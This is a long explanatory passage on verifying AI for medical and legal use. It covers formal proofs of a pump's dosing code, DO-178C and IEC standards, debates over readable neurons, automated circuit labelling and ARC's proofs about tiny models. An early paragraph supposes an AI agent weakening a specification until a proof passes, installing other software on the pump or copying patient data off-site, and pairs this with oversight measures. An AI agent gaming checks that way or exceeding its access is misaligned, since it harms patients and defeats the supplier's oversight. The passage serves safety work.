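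Anthropic's proofs avoid part of this risk because they cover the compiled code that the processor runs, but they rely on other assumptions. *Pre-QED* (2026) points out that the harness defines what counts as correct, so a library can return wrong results and still satisfy its proof if the harness doesn't check for them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such faults, which break unwritten rules about how software should work and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The proofs also assume that the formal description of the processor and the operating system is accurate. For the pump, they would also have to assume that the motor turns as instructed and that the nurse has connected a bag with the stated concentration.

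Finally, a proof about one routine doesn't cover anything else an AI agent does. An agent with access to the whole project could weaken the specification until the proof succeeds, install a different program on the pump, or copy patient data to another server. The hospital's supplier can reduce these risks by keeping the specification where the agent can't change it and having a separate system check the proof and build the program. The supplier would still need to limit and monitor what the agent does.

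### What safety standards demand

Standards for critical software mostly regulate evidence about the product and its development. In aviation, the main one is DO-178C. It assigns software a level from A to E according to the harm a failure could cause, with 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. Developers have to link every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the pump's corrected check, doses of −1, 5 and 25 would be enough to show this. They would not reveal how the routine handles missing values, but the standard separately requires tests with abnormal inputs. A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some of the testing with formal proofs.

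When a code-writing tool replaces a required step, DO-178C also requires the developer to qualify the tool, which means providing evidence that the tool itself is reliable. Qualification is not required if people fully verify the tool's output. By that logic, a language model could write flight software without anyone understanding the model, as long as its code went through every required check.

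IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, has four levels. At the highest, a system in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Since nobody can measure such a rate by testing the software, the standard prescribes stricter methods of design and verification at higher levels. Medical software, including the pump's, has its own standard, IEC 62304, which requires more documentation where a fault could do more harm.

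### Checking medical and legal answers

The pump runs the same few lines of code for every patient, so one proof covers them all. A model that recommends treatment writes a new answer each time, and a person or program has to check each one. Part of this checking is easy to automate. The hospital's program for rejecting out-of-range doses could also reject any answer that fails to recommend urgent assessment for a pregnant woman whose systolic blood pressure is 160 or more. Engineers can prove that the program applies these rules correctly, but doctors have to judge whether the rules are right.

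Other medical questions have no specification to check against. No formula determines whether it is better to ask about vision or appetite, and the correct answer may depend on facts missing from the record. Doctors can compare a model's recommendations with expert judgement or with what later happened to patients, but these comparisons have the same limits as other tests.

In the valve case, software could look up both of Calder's precedents in a database, compare every quotation with the original and flag decisions that later courts have overruled. It couldn't prove that stolen drawings should outweigh the ease of taking the valve apart, because the law leaves that judgment to the court.

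Translating such judgements into formal statements is error-prone. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the statements as well formed, but only 60.5% matched the original meaning. Medical guidelines and court decisions are much less precise than mathematics, so the share of accurate translations would probably be lower.

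When a decision, such as a drug dose, follows a fixed rule, a hospital can have the model write the rule as a program once. Doctors can then review the rule, engineers can verify the code, and the program can calculate each patient's dose without the model.

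## Readable neurons and automated circuit tracing

A verified program can replace the model when a drug dose follows a fixed rule, but it can't decide what to ask a pregnant patient next. Understanding how a model made that decision still requires looking inside it. For Haiku, this took a transcoder with 30 million features and then one to two hours of a specialist's time per token. Research from 2026 might reduce the need for both. Some researchers argue that a model's own neurons are readable, which would make the transcoder unnecessary. Others have used language models to group and label circuit parts.

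### The case for reading neurons directly

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that interpretability researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had earlier helped collect the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Landymore (2026) reported in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that a researcher there called it a "major moment in scientific history".

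The most famous mixed neuron, in the early image model InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, caused by a shortage of neurons. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

Cammarata also takes back one of his own findings. In 2019, he and Chris Olah described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons, and they concluded that the model stored the feature there for later neurons to read. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit of this type.

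Cammarata also ran an experiment, which is harder to dispute than new interpretations of old neurons. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If neurons combined unrelated concepts because the model had too few neurons, the small versions should have combined more of them. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. A small model had one neuron for cars, while a large model had several for different kinds of car. This is good evidence against superposition in that image model, though it doesn't settle whether superposition occurs in language models.

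Cammarata attributes many apparent mixtures in language-model neurons to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding to additional, related patterns as training goes on. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that it had two unrelated functions.

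### What the 90% counts

Many current language models use a gated MLP, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the activations entering the MLP, and g and u are learned lists of weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor decides the sign. For example, if g · x is 4, the gate's value is about 3.93. A second factor of 2 then gives an activation of about 7.86, and a second factor of −2 gives about −7.86. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the model's activations, so positive and negative values push them in opposite directions.

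One kind of text may drive a neuron strongly positive and another strongly negative, so a single label for both would seem incoherent. Cammarata therefore counts the positive and negative sides, which researchers call poles, separately. From what he calls preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. The model has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles, so 2% to 4% is about 66,000 to 131,000 poles.

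The percentages depend on how weak an activation the auditor still examines. One neuron's strongest activations concern Donald Trump, while its weaker ones also involve MAGA hats and people around him. Whether that counts as one job or several depends on the definition. The auditing tool also mistakenly reported unrelated jobs for a neuron about the Titanic. In many of these cases the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

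Cammarata examined small samples more closely, counting only strong activations, and found that about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He regards all these numbers as rough, and included one in the essay because early readers felt lost without it. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Some of the increase must come from better tools and newer models, but some may come from a broader idea of what counts as one job.

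A companion paper from Goodfire relies less on such judgements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its neurons into blocks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

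- Given a description, a language model told passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Simulated activations based on the description undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the damage that such a simulation could at best undo. This applies where the neuron is strongly active.
- From the descriptions, language models wrote passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

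The last result is impressive, because a vague description would be little help in writing such a passage. The 95% figure is less impressive, because if a neuron rarely fires, false flags could still far outnumber correct ones, as with the legal factors. Random text is also an easy contrast. Tigges and colleagues discuss a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes. On a random sample, a description that mentioned only Colorado would do almost as well as one that mentioned both.

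Cammarata reports similar results for open models with trillions of parameters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether the techniques apply to those laboratories' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

### What a neuron adds

Most neuron labels describe the texts that make a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead looks at what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, adds the name "John" in text about both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and who wrote the Gospel of John. A label based on the texts that activate this neuron would mix hacking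 with the Bible, even though the neuron makes the same contribution in both cases.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. A label that changed its meaning from layer to layer would be useless for tracing a chain.

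Their 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. A neuron could do one job in a medical text and another in a legal one, but never both at once. It would then count against the 90% but not towards the 1%.

Knowing what a neuron adds doesn't explain why it was necessary. The same "John" neuron contributes to two facts, so other neurons must determine whether the text is about a hacker's tool or a Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represent related concepts, so a person can interpret them individually, but the model's recall of the fact depends on how they work together.

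In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether such neurons are useful in practice. Neurons selected without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering with them worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

### How 90% and 0.01% can both be true

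Christopher Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and thought it didn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which tries to explain very small models completely, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models. He also wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

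The companion paper, published three weeks later, partly answers Potts because its descriptions make predictions that could have failed. It doesn't answer Hilton, whose figure seems to concern the computation as a whole.

Suppose the hospital's dosing model has one neuron for high creatinine and another for dialysis, and both labels are perfect. The labels would be the same if the model lowered the dose for each condition, if dialysis cancelled the effect of creatinine, or if the model ignored both. These cases differ in the weights that connect the two neurons to later ones. Qwen3-32B has about 33 billion weights. Ten-word labels for all its poles would total 33 million words, or one word per thousand weights. Even if every label were correct, the list would leave out most of what determines the answer. Hilton's 0.01% is a judgement about scale, because there is no agreed unit for measuring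 understanding.

The number of neurons a model uses is also large. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) extended Goodfire's test of weak activations to 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which form about 41 billion pairs. If 3% of the largest model's needed neurons were unreadable, each token would depend on more than 8,000 unreadable neurons.

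The same group found that neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked selective largely because the model had already sent similar tokens to the same expert. The group has not yet tested for this in the model Goodfire studied.

### ADAG: grouping and labelling by machine

Researchers can build circuits directly from neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so circuits need neither a transcoder nor nodes that represent its errors. In *ADAG*, the same four researchers (2026) then automated the interpretation with a program that produces a graph and labels its parts. They tested it mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

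The program multiplies each neuron's activation by a gradient, the rate at which the combined score of the five most likely next tokens changes with that activation. It keeps the neurons whose product exceeds 0.5% of the combined score. The attention patterns stay fixed, as in the Haiku graphs.

The program then computes an attribution profile for each neuron, which consists of two lists:

input_i = x_i · ∂a/∂x_i

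output_j = a × ∂s_j/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation, x_i is word i of the prompt, and s_j is the score of a possible next token j. The first list shows which words activated the neuron, and the second shows which answers it promoted or suppressed. Labels usually come from the text immediately around the point where a neuron fires, but Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens are enough to explain a neuron only in Llama's first three layers.

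Next, the program groups neurons with similar profiles. It measures the similarity A of two neurons' input lists and the similarity C of their output lists, sets negative values to zero, and combines the two:

S = 2AC / (A + C)

If A is 0.9 and C is 0.1, S is 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5. So two neurons that respond to the same words but have different effects get a low score. If one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, their score is zero. The program averages the scores over all prompts in which both neurons appear and divides the neurons into groups. A researcher has to choose the number of groups.

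For each group, a language model called the explainer proposes labels. In a separate call, a language model called the simulator receives a label and the texts, and predicts the profile without seeing the real one. The program keeps the label whose predictions correlate best with the real profile.

Arora and colleagues compared these labels with an expert's on eight groups that people had assembled for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The average correlation for the input lists was 0.77 for the program and 0.78 for the expert, and for the output lists it was 0.81 and 0.65. The comparison favours the program somewhat, because it kept the best of 20 attempts, and a language model did the scoring. The program's label for the group that promotes "Austin" scored 0.44 on the input list, compared with 0.67 for the expert's. Even a correlation of 0.8 leaves more than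 a third of the variation unexplained.

The full program, using 64 groups, gave sensible results on the Dallas question. Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", and switching off "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. But researchers already knew this circuit well, so they could easily recognise a correct account of it.

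### Labels that predict the wrong effect

The second test was harder and closer to medical use. In the prompt, a user has five pills left over from breakfast, has forgotten which to take next, and complains that the model has been giving ridiculous advice. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five at once. Arora and colleagues ran the program on about 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They then switched off or doubled each group on the original prompt, generated 50 answers each time, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether the advice was harmful. Without any change, 28% of the answers were harmful.

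| Label | Harmful answers with the group off | Harmful answers with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first group behaves as its label suggests. The second, which responds to the word "ridiculous", is a useful discovery because few people would have guessed that this word contributes so much to dangerous advice. But the last two labels would mislead a safety reviewer, because switching off those groups had the opposite effect from what the labels imply. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful answers, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. Both effects are far larger than the margin of about 7 points that comes from using only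 50 answers.

Arora and colleagues call the "urgent medication reminders" group "medical pronouns" in one place, but they think it handles general instruction-following, which neither name describes.

The baseline depends on an automatic judge, too. Chowdhury and colleagues had earlier reported harmful advice in 5.5% of answers to the same prompt, about a fifth of the rate Arora and colleagues found using a different judge, given different instructions.

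### One prompt or a whole capability

A circuit for one prompt explains how the model answered "Austin" when asked about Dallas, while a circuit for a capability should explain how the model finds the capital of any state, including in questions the researchers did not use to find the circuit. The hospital might use a circuit for one prompt to investigate a bad recommendation, but it would need a circuit for the capability to predict what the model will recommend for new patients.

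In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) look for the first kind by searching the model itself for a small set of connections that preserves its decision on a single query. They tested the method on tasks including arithmetic and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. On MMLU questions, a circuit with 1.3% of the model's connections recovered about 60% of its performance. Most connections are evidently unnecessary for roughly reproducing one decision, but the 40% of performance that the circuit did not recover could include whatever matters for an unusual patient.

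Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, look for the second kind. Their method, CircuitLasso, records activations on many inputs and uses regression to predict later features from earlier ones:

minimise ||Z_later − Aᵀ Z_earlier||² + λ ||A||₁

Each column of Z holds the feature activations for one input, and A holds the estimated connections. The penalty sets weak connections to zero, as it does with weak features in an SAE. The method needs no interventions, so it is fast.

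Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 16 small models with known, built-in circuits and on one further language task. They counted how many connections they would have to add or remove to turn the estimated circuit into the true one. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 such errors and 16 seconds per case. The best of the established methods they compared it with averaged 2.98 errors and 49 seconds. Most of CircuitLasso's errors were missing connections, so a connection's absence from the estimated circuit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

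Regression finds things that occur together, whether or not one causes the other. CircuitLasso, applied to GPT-2 small with 8,551 example sentences from linguistics publications, connected a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words such as "himself". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suspect it arose because the two concepts appear in the same sentences. The same could happen with age and kidney function in hospital records, and researchers would have to intervene on the model to find out which one it uses.

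They also used the regression to reduce gender bias in classifiers that predict a person's profession from a biography. People picked the gender-related features by hand, and the researchers set them to zero and retrained the classifier. With Gemma-2-9B, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 23.4% to 91.5%. A simpler probe on SAE features reached 91.0%, so the new method's main advantage is speed.

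An older study shows that an explanation of a model's capability can fail on new inputs. In 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. They identified attention heads that pick out the letter of the correct option, and found that a few dimensions of these heads' activations were enough for the standard task. These dimensions seemed to encode an option's position in the list. But when the researchers replaced the usual A, B, C and D with random letters, a change with no medical significance, this explanation only partly accounted for the heads' behaviour.

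### The cost of explaining one long answer

An answer of 1,500 tokens, a little over 1,000 words, is an ordinary length for a treatment plan. The time needed to explain answers token by token is

time = users × tokens per answer × (building + reading + testing)

Building a graph means computing it, reading it means grouping, labelling and understanding its parts, and testing it means running interventions. Reading alone took one to two hours per token for Haiku. At that rate, reading the graphs for one 1,500-token answer would take 1,500 to 3,000 hours, or 10 to 20 months of full-time work. For 1,000 such answers, it would take 1.5 to 3 million hours, or roughly 830 to 1,670 working years. If the success rate for Haiku's prompts held, about a quarter of the tokens would then have a satisfying explanation.

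Automation mostly reduces reading time. If a program like ADAG needed two minutes per token, one answer would take 50 hours of computing, which many machines could share. CircuitLasso reduces building time. For the biographies, it took 107 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908 seconds for an intervention-based method. Those times exclude the hours people spent interpreting features, which took longer.

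Testing takes less human time but still needs a lot of computing. The pills experiment tested 20 groups at two strengths, with 50 answers for each combination, so a single prompt required 2,000 generated answers.

Reading the explanations also takes time. If a doctor spent 10 seconds on each token's summary, reviewing one treatment plan would take more than four hours, far longer than checking the plan itself. A hospital could trace only the 20 or so tokens that contain drugs and doses, which would reduce even the manual work to between 20 and 40 hours. But a dose may depend on an earlier sentence in the same answer, such as a statement that the patient's kidneys are healthy, and the hospital would then have to trace that sentence too.

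No program can reduce the number of users or the length of their answers, but researchers would have to establish an account of a whole capability only once, regardless of either. The hospital would still need a way to recognise patients to whom the account does not apply, and the account of Chinchilla failed when only the letters changed.

### Catching wrong labels

Automation saves some human effort but introduces errors that people may not notice, so it needs its own tests. The simplest test is to score a label on texts that were not used to write or choose it. These texts should include near misses, such as a passage about healthy kidneys for a label that mentions kidney failure. The explainer and the simulator should also be different models. ADAG used Claude Haiku 4.5 for both when labelling output lists, so a wrong label could score highly if the model made the same mistake in both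 roles.

Interventions can also catch labels that predict a group's profile well but are wrong about its effect on the answer. A researcher or a program can write down how the label implies the answer will change when the group is switched off, then switch it off and compare. In the pills experiment, this would have shown at once that the label "medication safety deflection" was wrong. Researchers can use models with planted circuits, like the ones Yin and colleagues used, to measure how often a method misses real connections or reports false ones, although real models may be harder to trace.

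People can check a random sample of whatever remains. If an expert examined 300 labels and found no mistakes, the 3/n rule would support an error rate below about 1%. Across Qwen3-32B's poles, a 1% error rate would still mean about 33,000 wrong labels. The hospital would do better to have experts check every label that the explanation of a dose depends on.

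## Complete explanations and proofs for very small models

To guarantee what dose a model will recommend for a patient it was not tested on, someone has to derive the model's behaviour from its weights for every input it could receive. Correct labels for every neuron behind the dose would not be enough. Researchers have fully explained models with a few dozen weights and proved weaker statements about models with several thousand.

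### An explanation that covers every input

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to interpretability researchers. In one family, each model reads a list of numbers one at a time and must give the position of the second-largest. The smallest model in this family has 10 parameters and reads only two numbers, so it must give the position of the smaller one. ARC shows how to set its parameters by hand so that it is always right.

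This model stores two internal numbers, p and q, which start at zero. For each new input x, it computes

p_new = ReLU(−p + q + x)

q_new = ReLU(p − q − x)

At the end, the first position gets the score p − q and the second gets q − p. Call the inputs x₁ and x₂. After the first input, p − q equals x₁, whether x₁ is positive or negative. After the second, p is ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and q is ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so p − q equals x₂ − x₁. This short argument shows, for infinitely many inputs, that the first position gets the higher score exactly when the first number is smaller. With inputs 3 and 1, for example, the scores are −2 and 2, so the model points to the second position.

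Training produces similar but imperfect weights. ARC divided the trained model's possible inputs into six regions. In each region, the difference between the scores has the form a₁x₁ − a₂x₂. In four regions, the signs and relative sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, so the model errs when the two inputs are almost the same. ARC used the geometry to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating this rate by running the model would have taken tens of thousands of samples.

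### Proving a minimum accuracy

Larger models have too many regions to check one by one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a way to use a partial explanation. They look for a number b such that

accuracy of the model ≥ b

and prove that this holds. The proof consists of a program that computes b from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument that the program's result can never exceed the true accuracy of any model with this design. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. A program that always returned zero would give a valid but useless bound, which researchers call vacuous.

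Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. A computer can check them all, and the models' average accuracy is 99.92%. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be more than 10¹⁸ possible inputs.

A shorter proof has to use the models' mechanism, which is to attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the sequence 5, 9, 12, 7, the 12 gets about 97% of the attention. In 11, 11, 11, 12, it gets only about 53%, because the three 11s together get almost as much.

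Since attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of distracting numbers can't cause more error than the worst of them would alone. Gross and colleagues proved a version of this, showing that the model is right on a sequence if it is right on every simplified sequence that keeps the largest and last numbers and at most one other number from the original. If the proof also assumes the worst possible order, only about 180,000 cases remain. Reusing intermediate results reduces the computation further.

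The even shorter proofs in the table rely on more of the mechanism, such as the fact that attention to a number hardly depends on the last number in the sequence.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simplified sequences | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two sets of weights | 2 million | 61.0% |
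| The same, with cruder error estimates | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. For safety, though, the error rate matters more than the accuracy. The models are wrong on about 0.08% of sequences, but the second proof can only rule out error rates above 4.7%, which is nearly 60 times higher. The third proof can't rule out an error rate of 29%. A few thousand random tests would give a much closer estimate, with a small chance of being badly off.

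Researchers can also use the bounds to grade explanations, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends. Several of the shorter proofs replace the attention weights with one simple pattern. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same kind, bounds were tighter for models whose weights fit that pattern more closely. A wrong explanation can't produce a falsely high bound, because the proof assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

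### How small errors add up

That assumption is also the method's main weakness. The attention scores come from a product of several weight matrices. One pattern in this product is about 620 times stronger than the next, so a proof can ignore the rest with little error. Computing the whole product takes time, so a shorter proof would simplify each matrix before multiplying. The error in each matrix is again small, but Gross and colleagues had no short explanation of how these errors combine, so they had to assume the worst combination. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound trivial.

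Errors also grow from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which extends the method, uses a bound of this form:

e_ℓ ≤ K_ℓ × e_(ℓ−1) + r_ℓ

Here e_ℓ is the largest possible error after layer ℓ, r_ℓ is the new error made at that layer, and K_ℓ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If every layer adds an error of 0.01 and can double an existing one, the error after ten layers is at most 0.01 × 1,023, or about 10. In practice many errors point in different directions and partly cancel, but we can't assume this in a proof without justifying it.

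### Extensions since 2025

Gross and colleagues had to devise their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how, in principle, to derive a proof from a crosscoder, so the same method would work for any model that has one. A crosscoder is related to the sparse autoencoder and reconstructs the activations at many layers from one shared list of features. The researchers worked mainly with a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Their bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for a whole model.

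Part of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron, while the recipe treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of a neuron's total feature input. Training with an extra penalty raised this share to 80% but also increased reconstruction loss by 20%.

Other researchers use automatic verifiers, programs that calculate limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied them to circuits in image models. They prove that

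‖circuit(z) − model(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of x

where x is a chosen image. Circuits found by ordinary sampling failed this test even for minute changes to the image. The guarantee concerns only the match between circuit and model near the chosen images, so a circuit can pass while the model misclassifies the image.

Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit can look minimal when it isn't. Suppose a circuit contains one part that computes the answer and two others that cancel each other out. Removing any single part breaks the circuit, but removing both cancelling parts leaves a smaller circuit that works. A search that removes one part at a time would keep all three, and a researcher might then mistake the cancelling pair for part of the mechanism.

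In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined the sparse autoencoders and transcoders that stand in for parts of a language model. They replaced single words with synonyms and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. Across five model families, the average overlap (shared features divided by all features in either set) was between 37% and 79%. In one example, a paraphrase changed the dominant features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, so an auditor relying on them would have let a dangerous request through.

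Ladner and Althoff then calculated how far the stand-ins for GPT-2 could depart from the model anywhere in a region around such paraphrases. The calculated gaps were substantial and grew in later layers. A search for bad inputs also found larger actual errors in those layers, so cautious calculation does not fully explain the growth. Retraining one autoencoder to suit the verifier cut the proved limit by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature would stay among the strongest. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction after 21% of the single-word replacements.

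These results apply to one layer at a time. To cover the whole model, the region verified at each layer would have to contain every output the previous layer could produce. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified region was about five times too small.

### A model with 432 parameters

The largest model that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. The next model ARC studied in depth has 432 and finds the second-largest of ten numbers. This model updates 16 neurons after each number, using 16 weights for the input and 256 for the connections between neurons. Another 160 weights turn the result into ten scores. The model is 95.3% accurate on inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution.

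Two of the neurons, a and b, form an almost separate circuit that approximately computes

a_new = ReLU(a + b)

b_new = ReLU(x − a − b)

The sum a + b is the largest number so far, or zero if all have been negative. For the inputs 1.0, 0.4 and 1.5, the pair (a, b) becomes (0, 1.0), then (1.0, 0), then (1.0, 0.5). Three more neurons build on this circuit to measure how far the latest number falls below the largest so far, and two of them leave one earlier number out of the comparison.

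ARC extended this idea by building a 22-neuron model by hand that is 99% accurate. But the trained model has only 16 neurons, and ARC hasn't matched most of them to neurons in the handmade version. Most of the 11 unexplained neurons have many strong connections. The weights of the five explained neurons match the formulas only approximately, and ARC hasn't worked out the effect of these differences.

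### Estimating accuracy from the mechanism

ARC judges an explanation by whether it leads to a good estimate of the model's accuracy, derived from the weights, for less computation than sampling. Sampling means running the model on N random inputs and counting the correct answers. If the true accuracy is p, the average squared error of this estimate is

p(1 − p) / N

For the 432-parameter model, 10,000 samples give a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. An estimate based on the mechanism has to be at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. Because one estimate could be right by luck, ARC proposes adding noise to the weights to create many variants with different accuracies, then averaging the squared errors of the estimates across these variants.

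This test is demanding because the explanation has to account for the model's failures as well as its successes. Someone who knew only that the model compares numbers with a running maximum might expect it to be nearly perfect, and would miss the 4.7% of cases in which it is wrong. ARC says that matching sampling on this model would be a major research breakthrough.

ARC also has a stricter standard for full understanding, which measures in bits how much surprising information an explanation relies on. For the trained 10-parameter model, the total is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons between coefficients, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC considers the model fully understood because training plausibly had to fix about that much information. A list of every region in a deep network would fail this standard because it could require more bits than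 the weights.

ARC has beaten sampling on larger networks, but only ones with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) follows the distribution of activations through the layers instead of individual inputs. For one neuron whose input z follows a standard bell curve, the average of ReLU(z) can be calculated exactly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. For a whole network, the method tracks the average activations, how the activations vary together, and further quantities that describe departures from a bell curve.

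On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed depth and sufficiently small target error, its advantage grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, so it does not cover the ReLU networks used in the main experiments. The advantage was greatest for rare outputs, which tests are most likely to miss.

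Trained weights are harder to handle than random ones because training creates structure that a theory of random weights doesn't describe. ARC's *Competing with sampling* discusses progress on trained two-layer networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes handling trained networks as essential for practical use and still under way.

### Training models to have small circuits

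OpenAI researchers tried to make the models themselves easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they froze as many components as possible at their average values and kept the smallest circuit that still performed well. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the circuit severely damaged performance, which is good evidence that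 the model uses these components.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 connections, so the explanation omits 32, which may do other things in other code.

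Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that it would fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Knowing the mechanism revealed a fault that the original task had not shown. The explanation is not a proof, however, because the evidence for it comes from experiments on particular inputs.

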